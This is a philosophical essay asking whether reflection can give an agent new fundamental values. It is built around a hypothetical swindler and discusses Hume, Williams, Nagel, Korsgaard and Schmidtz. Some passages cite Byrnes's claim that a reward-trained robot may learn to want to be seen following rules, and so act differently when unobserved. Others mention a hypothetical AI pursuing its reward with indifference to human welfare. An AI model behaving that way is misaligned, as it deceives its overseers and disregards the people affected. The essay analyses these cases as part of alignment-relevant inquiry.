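# Can Reflection Alone Improve an Agent's Values?

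## What it would mean for reflection to change values

Reflection is thinking directed at one's own beliefs, desires or attention. It includes reasoning about what to do, self-examination and meditation. Nobody seriously doubts that reflection can change how people behave, but there is disagreement about whether it can change what they ultimately want or only make them better at getting what they already wanted. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, is usually cited for the view that reason only serves the desires a person already has.

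The dispute is easier to see in an extreme case, such as a swindler who has no concern for anyone else. Other people's pain doesn't trouble him, and their good opinion pleases him only when he can use it. He wants money, excitement, comfort, and his own safety. He takes up meditation because he sleeps badly. Ten years later he can rest his attention on his breath for an hour, watch an urge come up and let it pass, and explain accurately why he does what he does. Would he be any kinder?

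One answer is that meditation is a value-neutral skill, one that helps people achieve their goals without determining what those goals are. Physical fitness works the same way. Taking up running doesn't make a burglar steal less, and it probably helps him get away more often. The swindler's new calm might likewise make him a better liar.

Some meditators expect more than this. In a written dialogue, *Should rationalists be spiritual / Spirituality as overcoming delusion*, one speaker reports that people tend to become more loving and compassionate once they lose certain delusions. The speaker suggests this happens because a lot of hurtful behaviour comes from the mistaken belief that one needs something from the outside world to feel all right and can get it only by hurting others. The speaker calls the claim surprising, sees no strong prior reason for minds to work like this, and limits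 it to most people, "excluding maybe literal psychopaths". The speaker also grants that someone could use spiritual practice to become a fiercer warrior and never become compassionate.

So the two camps disagree less about the swindler than they seem to. If removing distortions reveals compassion, the compassion must already have been there, and he has none. Scientific American's *Buddhism, the Good and the Bad* applies the same idea to spiritual teachers, suggesting that an enlightened person with a strong innate leaning towards empathy becomes a caring guru, while one with an innate appetite for sex and power becomes an exploitative one. This is a writer's speculation after a retreat and shouldn't carry much weight, but it states the sceptical position clearly.

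### Values, drives and preferences

The word "value" covers several things that need to be distinguished here. A fundamental value is something an agent wants for its own sake (some writers call it a final or terminal goal). An instrumental value is something the agent wants only because it leads to something else. A commuter wants the bus ride instrumentally, and would stop taking it if her office moved next door. If we keep asking her why she wants the ride, then the job, then the wages, we eventually reach something she wants for its own sake. An agent can also value the same thing in both ways. Many people swim for their health, for example, but would continue even if it had no health benefit.

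An innate drive is a built-in source of motivation. Hunger and the avoidance of pain are clear examples, and an essay in the magazine Asterisk adds warmth, play and social bonding. In *Valence & Normativity* (2023), Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, warns against confusing drives with goals. On his account, the genome builds circuits that mark some experiences as good or bad, whereas a goal such as getting out of debt requires concepts that people learn only during their lives. Most adult desires are learned in this sense, from a taste for coffee to the ambition to become a doctor.

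A learned value need not be instrumental, though. A girl who practises the piano to please her mother may, at thirty, play alone for the sake of playing, which she wasn't born wanting to do. If cases like hers are what they seem, people do acquire new fundamental values. The remaining question is whether reflection can produce one, and whether it can do so in someone who has no social drive for that value to develop from. Byrnes would add that the pianist's pleasure still derives, perhaps indirectly, from drives she was born with.

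An agent can also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about its own preferences. Byrnes's example is a smoker who wants to quit. She feels the urge to smoke, notices that it gets in the way of quitting, and comes to dislike having it. Whether she smokes on a given evening depends partly on where her attention goes. If she thinks about the taste, she lights up, but if she thinks of herself as a person trying to quit, she may not. The craving and the wish to quit are both things she wants, and a meta-preference need not be kinder or wiser than the preference it is about. The swindler, for example, might despise his own laziness and wish he enjoyed planning frauds more.

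Stated values are what people say they care about when someone asks them. Byrnes calls these simply "values", and observes that they may have very little influence on what people do. A man may sincerely list "being a good friend" as one of his values and still be a bad friend. Byrnes expects such a man to feel bad about his record, deny it, make excuses, or avoid the subject, and would say that he never held the value only if he did none of these.

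### Four reasons to give the money back

Suppose that before he took up meditation, the swindler persuaded an elderly neighbour to hand over her savings to "invest". After his ten years of practice, he returns them. This looks like kindness, and reflection may well have caused it, but reflection could have done any of four different things to him.

Reflection might have corrected a robber's belief about means. He has thought hard about his career and noticed that victims talk and that honest dealing would have made him more money over the years. He still wants the money, but he has learned that robbing his neighbours is a poor way to get it.

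Reflection might instead have settled a conflict between values he already had. He always wanted both excitement and a quiet life, and for decades he alternated between them, running a fraud one year and hiding from its consequences the next. After reflecting, he has chosen the quiet life, which he could not have if he kept his neighbours' savings.

A third possibility is that he wants the same things as before, but to different degrees. Money used to excite him and now hardly does. He gives the money back because she keeps calling about it and he would rather she stopped.

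The remaining possibility is that he has gained a new fundamental value. He now cares that she is poor, and he cares about her situation for its own sake, not for any benefit to himself.

To see how these changes relate, suppose an agent scores each option by estimating how far it would serve each of the agent's fundamental values, multiplying each estimate by that value's weight, and adding up the results. Correcting a belief changes the estimates, and changing a value's strength changes its weight. Settling a conflict fixes weights that the agent had left vague or kept switching, and gaining a new fundamental value adds a term to the sum. Real minds are messier than this, but in the model a new value looks just like a weight that has risen from zero, and doubling a weight of zero leaves it at zero. Someone with a faint concern for others might strengthen it by attending to it, but the swindler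 has no such concern to strengthen. A real person who seems to resemble him may have a little, which is hard for an observer to distinguish from none.

### Taking away the payoff

Watching him hand over the money won't distinguish the four explanations. A better test is to remove what he gains by returning it and see whether he still does. In this version, the neighbour has forgotten that she gave him the savings, and it is certain that no court will hear of the matter and that nobody will telephone, thank him or think better of him. Returning the money still takes a little effort, such as a two-hour drive to her new address.

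He has a reason to make the drive only if he minds her being poor. If he had learned only that fraud doesn't pay, he would keep the money, because this time it does pay. If he had settled on a quiet life, he would also keep it, because doing so won't disturb that life. If he had merely lost interest in money, he wouldn't bother with the drive. The example includes the drive because, if giving up the money took no effort, he might do it out of indifference and appear generous.

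Byrnes draws a related contrast in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025). Most people follow social norms even when nobody is watching, and take pride in doing so. He attributes this to Approval Reward, a proposed human drive that makes the real or imagined approval of others rewarding. He contrasts such people with a hypothetical robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button each time he notices it following a rule. Byrnes thinks the robot would come to want its owner to notice it following rules, which is different from wanting to follow them. The person and the robot behave alike when others are present, but may behave differently when alone. Byrnes argues this from how reward learning works and reports no experiment.

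The test is far from conclusive. A man who has dealt honestly for ten years may continue out of habit for a while after honesty stops benefiting him, so it helps to wait, or to test him in a situation where he has no habit. He also has to believe that the benefit is gone, and a swindler is especially likely to suspect a hidden camera. Failing the test doesn't prove a lack of concern, because someone may truly care about the neighbour and still decide that two hours is too far. Almost everyone fails if the sacrifice is large enough. Passing shows that he has the concern now, but this is evidence of a new value only if somebody established that he lacked it before.

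Inner rewards make it hardest to tell whether someone values helping others for its own sake. A man who secretly gives money to a poor neighbour may enjoy thinking well of himself, and if every private satisfaction counts as a reward, then nobody has ever helped another person purely for that person's sake. It seems fairer to ask what the satisfaction depends on. Suppose he could take a pill that gave him the same satisfaction but left the neighbour poor. If he would be just as willing to take the pill, he was giving for the satisfaction.

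Asking the swindler whether he has changed would be much easier, but people have motives for what they say. Byrnes argues that this affects even sincere speakers. When someone says "I care about my family", he is mostly thinking about saying it, and so about how the listener will take it and what sort of person it makes him. Actually caring for them lies in the future and motivates him less. Professed values therefore lean towards whatever sounds good. This argument rests on a theory of motivation, not measurements, but it fits the ordinary experience of New Year's resolutions. The swindler may also be lying. He has spent ten years among people who talk about compassion, so he knows the vocabulary, and he can see what it would do for his reputation. His saying that he has changed should move an observer a little, but what he does when he breaks his word, and whether it bothers him when nobody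 is watching, should count for more.

### Improved by what standard?

Whether a change in values makes someone better depends on the standard used, whereas "kinder" has a fairly clear meaning. Judged by his original values, the swindler improves if he becomes a more patient thief who is harder to detect, and gets worse if he develops a conscience. But if he did develop one, he would see it as the improvement and his thefts as the failing. Any change in fundamental values will tend to look good to the person who has undergone it, so his approval afterwards can't settle whether it was an improvement. Byrnes similarly worries that changes in human values over the generations may be closer to a random walk than to progress, and that they feel like progress because each generation judges them by its own values.

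An outside standard is therefore necessary, and concern for others can serve as a working standard. An agent has this concern if it treats the welfare of other beings as in itself a reason to act. No particular feeling is required. Someone who helps out of settled principle, without feeling sympathy, meets the standard as long as the help doesn't depend on getting something in return.

Using concern for others as the standard does not settle ethics. Such concern does not determine how to weigh one person against another, or what to do when kindness and honesty conflict, and well-meaning people do a good deal of harm. Byrnes doubts that moral reasoning has a fixed end point, or that different people would reach the same one. The reasons for choosing concern for others are practical: the swindler lacks it, most ethical traditions regard its absence as a defect, and an observer can at least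 try to detect it from outside.

### An agent that wants nothing

The swindler is easy to confuse with an agent that has no motivation at all. Robert Wright describes that possibility in *Why Buddhism Is True*, in a passage quoted by a contribution to *Your Book Review*. He calls it a nihilism problem in Buddhist philosophy, where a person might just sit there "not having any particular desire for things to change".

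An agent like that would have no reason to reflect. It would not care whether its beliefs were true or whether its desires fitted together, and if it happened to start a line of thought, it would have no reason to continue. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether reflection could improve its values.

The swindler wants to sleep, to stay out of prison and to understand himself well enough to stop making expensive mistakes, and each of these gives him a reason to meditate and reason carefully. He lacks only social motives, meaning those that respond to other people's welfare or opinion. This makes him a useful case, because his other motives start his reflection and give it a direction, and we can ask where it could lead. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes a hypothetical AI that is capable and brain-like and pursues something close to its programmed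 reward with "callous indifference to human welfare". Like the swindler, this AI has many motives, but none of them concern other people.

Enough practice might conceivably make the swindler somewhat more like Wright's motionless sitter. If he loses his appetite for money and excitement and gains nothing in their place, his neighbours are safer, but he cares about them no more than he did before.

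### What kinds of evidence bear on it

No single line of research lets us observe the swindler directly. Philosophical argument and models of learning can show what follows from given assumptions, for instance that an agent built in a certain way would reflect forever without coming to care about anyone, but not that people are built that way. Byrnes's theory of human drives is among the more detailed, but the Asterisk essay, which is sympathetic to it, calls it "far from validated in its details".

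Clinical cases come closest to an agent with no concern for others, especially people with psychopathy, whose concern is unusually weak but not absent. Their treatment also generally involves therapists, rules and incentives, so a patient who improves has had much more than his own reflection to help him.

Randomised trials of meditation are better at isolating a cause, because participants are assigned at random to practise or not. They mostly recruit ordinary volunteers, who already care about other people to some degree. A positive result would therefore be good evidence that practice can strengthen concern for others, but it wouldn't show whether practice can create that concern in someone who has none.

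Experiments on language models allow a kind of control that clinical studies don't. A researcher can run the same dilemma a thousand times, with and without a period of reasoning, and remove the incentive by editing a sentence. But imitation of human writing does much to shape these models, as Byrnes points out, and they already show some of the behaviour that he attributes to Approval Reward in people. A model that reasons its way to a kinder answer may be drawing on concern for others that it learned from human writing before it began reasoning.

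## The argument that reflection only serves existing motives

In 1739, philosophers and ordinary people commonly believed that reason and passion competed for control of a person, and they called people good to the extent that reason won. G. J. Mattey, in his notes on Hume, traces this view back at least to Plato's *Republic* and names the Stoics as its most prominent supporters. Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, replied that reason cannot oppose passion, because reason alone cannot motivate action. If Hume was right, reasoning could have taught the swindler a lot about how to get what he wanted, but could not have given him anything new to want for its own sake.

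### Hume's premises

Hume divides reasoning into two kinds. Demonstration deals with abstract relations between ideas, as in mathematics. The other kind uses experience to work out what causes what.

Hume argues that mathematics by itself never moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts with a customer because he wants to know what sum will settle the debt. Someone with no debts and no curiosity could look at the same figures and have no motive to add them up.

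Reasoning about causes influences action more directly, but Hume thinks it only directs motives that people already have. When people expect pain or pleasure from something, they want to avoid it or get it, and they then come to want or avoid whatever is connected with it. A man who dreads toothache and learns that sugar causes it may start refusing sweets. The discovery matters to him only because he already wanted to avoid toothache. If he were indifferent to both sugar and toothache, learning that one causes the other would not give him a motive to do anything.

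Hume concludes that reason alone can't produce an action, and he then argues that it can't prevent one either. To stop a man who is about to hit someone, reason would have to push him the other way, and that push, acting alone, could have moved him to do something. Since reason alone can't do that, whatever holds the man back must be another passion, such as fear of being hit in return. This is the context of Hume's famous remark that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

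Hume gives a separate argument that passions can't conflict with the truth because, unlike beliefs, they don't represent anything. He compares being angry to being thirsty or more than five feet tall. People can call a passion unreasonable only when it comes with a mistaken judgement, either that its object exists or that the chosen means will work. Hume says he would stop longing for a fruit as soon as someone convinced him that it didn't taste good. Where there is no such mistake, reasoning has nothing to correct, even in a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than scratch his finger.

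Hume also writes that it is consistent with reason for him to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the least uneasiness. So the argument doesn't favour selfishness, since selfish and selfless people may reason equally well from different motives.

Hume also explains why people seem to experience a fight between reason and passion. Some passions are calm, and produce so little feeling that people mistake them for conclusions of reason. His examples include benevolence, love of life and kindness to children. On Hume's account, a woman who cools down after a quarrel and decides to apologise is moved by goodwill, which prevailed once her anger faded, though she may credit reason. When meditators report that compassion appears as the mind settles, he could say that settling weakens the violent passions and leaves the calm ones to guide action, and that most people's calm passions include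 some benevolence. The swindler has no benevolence, so settling his mind would leave him with a steady attachment to his own life and comfort.

This argument works only if Hume's list of what reasoning can do is complete. If reasoning also includes its own principles about what to aim at, his conclusion doesn't follow. Christine Korsgaard's reply to both Hume and Williams starts from this point.

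### Desires, beliefs and a film about factory workers

Philosophers now usually state Hume's view in terms of desires and beliefs. A woman boards a bus because she wants to reach the train station and believes that the bus goes there. She would not board it because of the belief alone. Neil Sinhababu, a philosopher at the National University of Singapore, defends a strict version of this view in his book *Humean Nature* (2017), which he summarises in *Précis of Humean Nature* (2018).

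His theory of action is that a person is motivated to do something if and only if she desires some end and believes that doing it would make that end more probable. His theory of reasoning concerns where desires come from. Reasoning produces a desire for a means if and only if it combines a desire for some end with a belief that the means would make the end more probable. It removes a desire only by breaking up such a combination.

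The theory of reasoning matters more for the swindler. Someone could accept that every action needs a desire and still think that reasoning can supply the desire. Michael Smith, the best-known recent defender of a Humean view, thinks roughly this. On his account, a person who comes to believe that an action is right can acquire a new desire to do it through reasoning. Sinhababu accuses him of "betraying Hume to the Kantians". If Smith is right, the swindler might work out that he ought to return the savings and want to return them as a result.

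Sinhababu presents his theory as an empirical claim about human beings. His evidence is that desires do more than cause action. A hungry person is pleased to hear that dinner will be good, notices food that other people walk past, and wants it more when she can smell it. Sinhababu finds the same effects in motives that people usually consider grander than desire. A man who takes promises seriously gets anxious when he looks likely to break one. He keeps thinking about the person he made it to, feels relieved if he finds a way to keep it, and feels worse if he has to look her in the eye. These are the effects of an aversion, which Sinhababu counts as a type of desire. A critic could reply that beliefs about duty also have these effects. Sinhababu answers that this gives beliefs all the properties of desires, which complicates the psychology without explaining anything more.

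Stephen Darwall offers a counterexample. Roberta grows up comfortably in a small community and knows little about how people suffer elsewhere. At university she sees a film about workers whose employers exploit them brutally. She is shocked and helps organise a boycott. Darwall thinks she formed a new desire from her beliefs alone. Sinhababu replies that her shock is evidence that she already had an aversion to suffering, because people feel displeasure when they learn that something they didn't want to be true is true.

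Nomy Arpaly's review of *Humean Nature* (2018) clarifies the point with a sadistic counterpart of Roberta's who enjoys the film and starts looking into owning a sweatshop. The two viewers learn the same facts but wanted different things beforehand. Arpaly finds Sinhababu's reply convincing and adds the case of Carrie, a carefree woman who reads about the dangers of not saving for retirement and anxiously starts to save. It seems natural to say that Carrie wanted to be well off in old age all along.

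The reply is plausible for Roberta, but it would be hard to prove wrong. If a new fact upsets someone and she acts on it, Sinhababu can say that she already had the aversion, and if it doesn't upset her, he can say that she lacked it. A desire that first arose during the film might have produced the same shock. To tell the difference, we would need to know what Roberta was like before the film, such as whether she had minded when someone in her own town was hurt.

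Arpaly also doubts that feelings and motives correspond as closely as Sinhababu suggests. She points out that a person can love a daydream and still refuse to make it real, even for money. If someone can enjoy imagining something without being motivated to do it, someone can probably also be distressed by something without being motivated to act on it. Roberta's distress would then be weaker evidence that she already had a motive to help.

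Even on Sinhababu's theory, reflection can change behaviour a great deal. He holds that a desire's effects grow in proportion to how vividly a person senses or imagines its object. He says he procrastinated, for example, because his friends' Facebook posts were more vivid to him than the long-term benefits of finishing his article. People exercise willpower by moving their attention away from the temptation or towards the goal, and someone with ten years of attention training might be very good at this. Similarly, a woman could strengthen a faint concern for her neighbours by picturing their lives in detail, but this would not work for the swindler, who has no such concern to strengthen.

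### Williams on what a person has reason to do

In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams (1979) asked a slightly different question: when does someone have a reason to do something? His answer starts from the person's "subjective motivational set", or S. In the wording that Williams later preferred, a person has a reason to act only if a sound deliberative route leads from his S to the action. Roughly, he must be able to come to want to do it by reasoning well from the motives he has. Williams calls such reasons internal. An external reason would be one that a person has regardless of his motives.

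Williams's best-known example shows why the route has to be sound. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. His desire and belief explain why he reaches for the bottle, and relative to that belief he is acting rationally. Still, Williams thinks it would be very odd to say that the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. The man only thinks he has one. A desire gives someone no reason to act if the desire depends on a false belief, or if he is wrong that the action would satisfy it.

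People can also have reasons they don't know about. Suppose the swindler's neighbour has a detective son who has just started asking about her savings. The swindler wants to stay out of prison, so he has a reason to return the money even before he hears of the son. Learning about the son would change what the swindler does but not his fundamental values.

Williams counts much more as deliberation than finding means to ends. A person might work out how to satisfy two desires by acting on one before the other, or decide which of two conflicting aims matters more to him. Someone who wants an entertaining evening has to decide what would make it entertaining. Deliberation can also involve imagination. A man who dreams of running a country pub may picture the early deliveries and the drunks in enough detail to lose the desire. Williams says that imagination can also create new desires. He includes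 emotional reactions, personal loyalties and long-term projects in S, the set of a person's existing motivations, and says that none of them has to be selfish. He declines to say exactly where deliberation ends, and sees "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion".

So Williams allows much more change than the claim that reflection only serves existing motives would suggest. On his view, someone could start reflecting with one set of desires and finish with a noticeably different set. Sinhababu would probably say that in many of these cases, imagination made the person feel a desire they already had. It is often hard to tell which description is right, for the same reason as in Roberta's case.

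Williams thinks deliberation cannot bring some people to do what others say they should, and he takes his example from a Henry James story. Owen Wingrave comes from a family of soldiers, who insist that he join the army. Owen hates everything about military life, and none of his existing motives would lead him to enlist, however well he deliberated. His family still say there is a reason for him to enlist, and Williams asks what they could mean by this.

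A reason must be something that someone can act on. Owen could act on his family's reason only if he came to believe in it, which would require a motive he now lacks. A moving speech might give him that motive, but it wouldn't show that he had been irrational before he heard it. Acquiring the motive would show this only if he did so by deliberating correctly. Williams argues that Owen has no existing motive from which correct deliberation could lead him to the new one, and that if he had one, the reason would already have been internal.

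Suppose the swindler is in Owen's place, and again the neighbour has forgotten the money and nobody will ever find out. Williams would say that the swindler has no reason to return it unless something in the swindler's S leads to doing so. Williams would still be willing to call him cruel or selfish. He denies only that the swindler must be irrational, and remarks that the trouble with an egoistic person "is not characteristically irrationality". He also thinks that people have good reason to encourage less selfish motives in one another.

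*The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* considers whether Williams's view fails on its own terms because it relies on the idea of a rationally sound route. If the man with the petrol would be making a mistake even if he didn't care whether his beliefs were true, then at least one standard applies to him whatever his motives are, and a critic can ask why there couldn't be a moral one too. Williams might answer that almost anyone who wants anything needs true beliefs to get it, whereas plenty of people can get what they want without caring about their neighbours. That seems a fair answer, though it makes the standard of truth depend on motives again, which some critics will think is the wrong way round.

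The swindler has no social motives because the example stipulates it. Williams stresses how seldom we know that a real person lacks the relevant motive. He discusses someone who needs medicine but says, persuasively, that he has no interest in his health. We may keep telling him that he has a reason to take it because we suspect that at some level he wants to be well. Similarly, someone who tells a real swindler to think about what he did to that woman is guessing that he has some concern to appeal to, and the guess may well be right.

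### Reflection as a skill

Hume's argument is about reasoning, but meditation isn't necessarily reasoning. A person who watches his breath for an hour needn't draw any conclusions. One could therefore accept everything Hume says and still hope that meditation would make the swindler kinder. The comparison with physical fitness suggests a broader argument that covers meditation too:

1. A skill helps its owner reach whatever ends he has, without settling which ends those are.
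2. Meditation, self-examination and reasoning are skills.
3. Therefore, meditation, self-examination and reasoning do not settle which ends their owner has.

Something close to step 1 appears in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which describes an ability called cleverness. A clever person can work out how to achieve whatever goal he has set himself, and then achieve it. If the goal is noble, Aristotle praises the cleverness. If the goal is bad, the cleverness is "mere smartness" in W. D. Ross's translation and "ruthless" in another. A clever but bad man can calculate correctly, get exactly what he wanted, and end up with a great evil.

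Aristotle contrasts cleverness with practical wisdom, which is the ability to deliberate well about how to live a good life as a whole. Practical wisdom requires cleverness, but it also requires good character, because wickedness makes people mistaken about the ends their deliberation starts from. Virtue makes a person aim at the right end, and practical wisdom makes him take the right means to it.

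He also gives a useful test for telling a skill from a virtue. With a skill, someone who makes a mistake on purpose is better than someone who makes it by accident. A pianist who plays a wrong note as a joke may still be an excellent pianist. The reverse is true of virtues and practical wisdom, so a man who is cruel on purpose is worse than one who hurts people through clumsiness. By this test, steady attention is a skill. An experienced meditator who lets his mind wander because he feels like daydreaming is no worse at meditating, but if he is unkind because he feels like it, that counts against his kindness.

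Aristotle therefore supports only part of the skills argument. He agrees that reasoning can serve any end if it means cleverness, but he would deny that it is a skill at all if it means practical wisdom. Reflection still wouldn't help the swindler much, because he would have to become good before he could become practically wise. But Aristotle's view does explain why reflection could matter so much to other people. He thinks that children and animals have natural tendencies towards virtue, and that these can do harm without reason to guide them, just as a strong man who can't see may fall badly. Someone who is naturally generous but gives money to every fraudster who asks has a lot to gain from thinking more carefully.

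Immanuel Kant begins *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), often known in English as the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, by claiming that only a good will is good without qualification. Self-control and calm deliberation, which people hope to gain from meditation, may look like part of a person's inner worth, but they can become extremely bad without a good will. Kant says a scoundrel's coolness makes him far more dangerous, and also more abominable in our eyes than he would have been without it. He also describes rules of skill, which are rules for reaching an end, whether or not that end is good. A physician who wants to cure his patient and a poisoner who wants to kill him both need such rules, and their rules may be equally good for getting those results.

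Kant would reject the skills argument as a whole, however, because he holds that some requirements of reason apply to people whatever they want. His example of the scoundrel shows that calm and self-control are not enough to make someone good, but it doesn't show that reason can't.

### Practices with a moral content

Some reflective practices seem to have ends built into them, which is a problem for the claim that all of them are neutral skills. Compassion meditation, in which people practise wishing others well, is one example. Self-examination can be another, depending on what a person asks himself. Suppose the swindler reviews his day in a diary each evening. Asking where he lost money will make him a better swindler. Asking whom he hurt and how he could make it up to them is a different practice, even though it requires the same memory and honesty.

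A defender of the argument can point out that people may take up such practices for any reason. The swindler might wish his neighbours well for twenty minutes a night because it helps him sleep, or fill in the second diary to impress a parole board. A practice directs his attention to something but doesn't guarantee that he will come to care about it. Aristotle makes the related point that people can do just acts without being just, if they do them unwillingly or for some ulterior reason.

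But if the practice did make the swindler care about his neighbours, it would have helped to settle one of his ends, and it would be strange to call it neutral just because he took it up to sleep better. The defender should say instead that the direction came from the teacher or religious tradition that chose the words he followed. This is closer to moral education than to reflection alone. The skills argument therefore works best for practices that leave their content open, such as watching the breath or checking whether one's plans are consistent.

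### Changes nobody was aiming at

Even a practice with no moral content might, as a side effect, change what someone wants. A student may learn Italian to get a job and discover a love of Italian poetry that she wouldn't have acquired without learning the language. Similarly, a fraudster who studies people's faces to deceive them might, after enough years, start to mind when they look frightened.

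Hume describes something similar later in the *Treatise*, in his discussion of custom. He says that repeating an action first makes it easier and then gives people an inclination towards it, and that repetition can even turn something painful into a pleasure. This is consistent with his claims about reason, because the new inclination comes from habit rather than argument. Arpaly likewise accepts that people can act from blind habit or from emotional reactions that involve no reasoning, although she agrees with Sinhababu about much else. Hume and Williams deny only that reasoning can produce certain changes, not that the changes happen.

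The skills argument is weaker here than it looks. It concludes that having a skill does not determine a person's goals, but practising the skill may still change them. For example, a burglar who runs every morning may come to prefer running to burglary. Whether meditation changes people's goals in this way is an empirical question that no definition of "skill" can answer.

Side effects can also go in the wrong direction. Suppose the swindler did have a trace of pity, and had spent ten years learning to notice a feeling and let it pass. He could use this skill to let go of a craving for cigarettes, but he could equally use it to let go of the urge to stop swindling an old woman when she starts to cry. Nothing about the skill makes the first use more likely than the second.

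### How much is left

The sceptic can still say that being good at reflection is no evidence that an agent is good. We can know that a man is calm, attentive and honest with himself about his motives without knowing what those motives are. The sceptic can also say that an agent with no concern for others won't acquire it by reasoning only about facts and about means to its ends. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes similarly expects that reflection would mostly make an AI without Approval Reward better at pursuing the desires it already has.

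The sceptic can't say that ten years of practice must leave the swindler's fundamental values unchanged, because habit or a vivid experience might change them without argument. He also can't rule out a change through reasoning unless he can defend Hume's view of reasoning, which neither Kant nor Korsgaard accepts.

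## Arguments that reflection can produce new ends

Several later philosophers think Hume's list of what reasoning can do is too short. Some argue that reason itself tells people what to aim at. Others accept most of what Hume says about reasoning but think people can acquire new ends by reflecting, for instance when they choose a career or try to see someone fairly. These philosophers mostly had ordinary people in mind, and the swindler is a harder case because he starts with no social motives.

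### A winter coat in August

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel argues that reasoning can produce desires. Some desires, such as hunger, simply come over people. Others are "motivated" desires, which people have because they have recognised a reason. For example, a man might buy a winter coat in August because the shops are selling them cheaply, though he isn't cold and nothing about the coat appeals to him at the moment. A follower of Hume would explain the purchase by the man's present desire to be comfortable later. Nagel accepts that the man wants to buy the coat, but thinks this desire results from his reasoning. The man sees that he will have a reason to keep warm in January, takes this as a reason to act now, and so wants the coat.

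Nagel then argues that the same thing can happen between people. A man who plans ahead treats January as no less real than August, and Nagel thinks he should likewise see himself as one person among others who are equally real. If his own pain gives people a reason to relieve it, then so does anyone else's. Nagel appeals to the familiar question, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" Most people who lose their savings to a thief would resent the theft as well as dislike it, which suggests they think the thief had a reason not to take the money. If the swindler would think so in his neighbour's place, he has to accept that he had the same reason to leave her savings alone.

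This is the boldest of the arguments for new ends, because it requires no sympathy, only an agent who plans ahead and reasons consistently. A Humean can resist its first step by saying that the man with the coat has always cared about his own future, as nearly everyone does. But the swindler's best objection is to a later step. He can be furious at a pickpocket who takes his wallet without believing that the pickpocket had any reason to leave it alone. He may see the pickpocket as a chess player sees an opponent who has just captured her queen. He would then hold that everyone has reason to avoid their own pain and nobody has reason to relieve anyone else's, which applies the same rule to everybody. Nagel replies that such a man can't make the same judgements about himself when he looks at himself from outside, as merely one person among many. That may be true, but it isn't clear why the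 swindler has to base his decisions on that view.

### Being moved by a reason

Even if Nagel's argument were sound, Hume would doubt that it could move anyone who lacked a suitable passion. Korsgaard answers this doubt in "Skepticism about Practical Reason". Russell, in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, explains that she separates doubt about content (whether reason can tell us what to aim at) from doubt about motivation (whether its conclusions could move us if it did). She argues that the doubt about motivation depends entirely on the doubt about content.

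Korsgaard agrees with Williams that a reason must be capable of motivating people, but adds that it need only be capable of doing so insofar as they are rational, which they aren't always. A man might want his toothache to stop, know that the dentist could stop it today, and still not call. Hume has to say that the man doesn't really want relief, or that he wants something else more. Korsgaard thinks the man may simply be failing to respond to a reason he recognises, perhaps because of grief, rage or illness. She also thinks we can imagine a creature that reasons perfectly well about causes but is never moved to use its conclusions. So even ordinary reasoning about means depends on an agent who responds to reasons, and someone's failure to respond doesn't prove that he has no reason.

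This gives Korsgaard an answer to Williams. She suggests that every rational agent's existing motives may include a capacity to respond to whatever reason requires. The swindler would then have a relevant motive, though not a social one.

Russell objects that Korsgaard never explains where the motivation comes from. When wood fails to catch fire, we may find that it was damp, but a chemist can also explain why dry wood burns. Russell wants a similar explanation of how reason motivates. Korsgaard's answer is that reasons motivate rational people just as sound arguments convince them. Russell thinks this comparison fails where it matters most, because a person can accept a conclusion without doing anything, whereas a practical reason has to make him act.

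Grief and illness tend to disrupt a person's response to reasons of many kinds, but the swindler responds promptly to reasons that concern prison, toothache or money. Only other people's welfare leaves him unmoved. Korsgaard could say that something is blocking his response in this one area, but the obvious candidate is that he doesn't care about other people, which was Hume's explanation. Her argument shows that his indifference doesn't prove he lacks a reason to return the savings, but to show that he has one, she would still need an argument, like Nagel's, that reason requires him to return them.

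### Finding something to live for

A follower of Hume could accept Schmidtz's account, in *Choosing Ends* (2008), of how people come to have new ends. He describes Kate, a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but wants to do something. She wants a career and settles on surgery. Later she pursues surgery for its own sake, and would continue even if it brought her no prestige. Schmidtz calls her original wish for a career a "maieutic" end, after the Greek word for midwifery, because a person achieves such an end by coming to have other ends.

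Schmidtz argues that Kate can want surgery for its own sake, and not just as a means to having a career, because people can choose an end for one reason and pursue it for another. He may have nurtured his own love of writing because it would help him get a university job, but it doesn't follow that he will lose interest in writing when he retires. If Kate had wanted only prestige, she would have no reason to continue once she stopped caring about it. Her teenage wish to find a career is different, because she fulfilled it by settling on surgery, which she still pursues now that the wish is gone. Schmidtz compares such starting points to launching pads, which a rocket needs and then leaves behind.

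Schmidtz thinks the most general end of this kind is finding something to live for. A desire to survive can start the search, because people who have something to live for have a stronger will to survive. A desire for happiness or a dislike of boredom can also start it, and none of these motives is social. He concedes in a note that his argument doesn't apply to someone with no wish to live, unless some other desire can start the search. So it doesn't apply to Wright's motionless sitter, but it can still apply to the swindler.

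The argument works fairly well for the swindler. Suppose that fraud has made him rich enough to stop, and he is bored. He thinks over his options and decides to restore wooden boats. He is clumsy and impatient at first, but after five years he values the work for its own sake. Reflection has helped him gain a new fundamental value. So an agent with no social motives can gain such a value through reflection, although this one does not benefit other people.

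Schmidtz's account allows him to choose to care about people in the same way. He might read that affectionate people live longer and decide, for purely selfish reasons, to become affectionate, since his reason for choosing the end needn't be his later reason for pursuing it. But this would be an odd choice. By his present standards, any money he later gave to widows would be wasted, so he would have to expect a lot of health or happiness in return.

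A more serious difficulty is that deciding to care about someone doesn't make it happen. Schmidtz says that people come to love someone gradually, and largely through habit. The swindler can decide to have tea with his neighbour every Sunday. Most people would grow somewhat fond of her after a year of this, but they start with a liking for company that he lacks. He might come to enjoy only the food. He can use reflection to choose the end and plan the visits, but whether he comes to care depends on something else in him.

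### Learning to hear the music

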